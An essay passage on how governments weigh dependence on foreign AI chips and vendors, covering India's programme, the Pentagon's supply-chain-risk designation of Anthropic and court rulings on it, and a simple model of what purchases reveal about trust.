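India has taken a much softer approach to AI chips than to Chinese cameras, which it treats as a threat that needs inspecting now. Its national AI programme offers researchers and start-ups subsidised use of more than 38,000 AI chips, many of them Nvidia's. The government also wants an Indian GPU within a few years, and in February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip supply chains. India seems to regard its dependence on American chips as a problem to reduce slowly.

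### The Pentagon as a worried buyer

The United States has shown similar distrust of an American vendor, Anthropic, whose Claude AI models the Pentagon used. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work.

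On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court asked whether that fear was reasonable and did not require proof that Anthropic had sabotaged anything.

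A foreign ministry could make much the same argument about a chip whose firmware only Nvidia can sign. Its case might be stronger, because it does not share a government and courts with its vendor as the Pentagon does. But Anthropic had openly tried to limit how the military used its product, whereas Nvidia has spent years arguing against kill switches. American courts also tend to defer to the executive on national security. The ruling makes it harder for the US government to dismiss such fears as paranoia, but it is not evidence that any chipmaker would obey an order to disable its products.

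A federal judge in San Francisco had reached the opposite result in August, finding that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the government had made two designations under different laws, so both decisions could stand. The California decision shows that a buyer may cite security when it has another motive. That possibility also makes China's accusation against the H20 hard to judge.

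The Pentagon could also act on its fear and still buy capable AI models, because several other American companies sell them, but few governments could stop buying from Nvidia as easily.

### What a purchase reveals about trust

A purchase puts an upper limit on how likely the buyer thinks it is that the chips will be disabled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American chips are worth $1 billion more to a company than the next best chips, and that it would lose $10 billion if someone disabled them. The company should buy the American chips if it thinks the chance of that is below 10%. An observer who sees the order can infer that the company's estimate is under 10%, but not whether it is 9% or zero.

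The company's government may count a larger loss than the company does. If a shutdown would cost the whole country $50 billion, as in the earlier example, the government should object if the chance of one is above 2%. If both put the chance at 5%, the company would order the chips and the government would try to stop it. Chinese companies and regulators could therefore agree on the chance of a shutdown and still behave as they have since 2025.

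A government's refusal to buy chips is just as hard to interpret when it also has domestic chipmakers to protect. Where a buyer uses the chips it does get is more revealing. Beijing reportedly decided to keep H200s out of its military and power grid while letting ByteDance have some, which is better evidence of its fears than either the accusation of July 2025 or the $35 billion of orders. Few comparable decisions elsewhere are publicly known, because ministries rarely announce which of their systems run on American chips or whether those systems can reach the internet.
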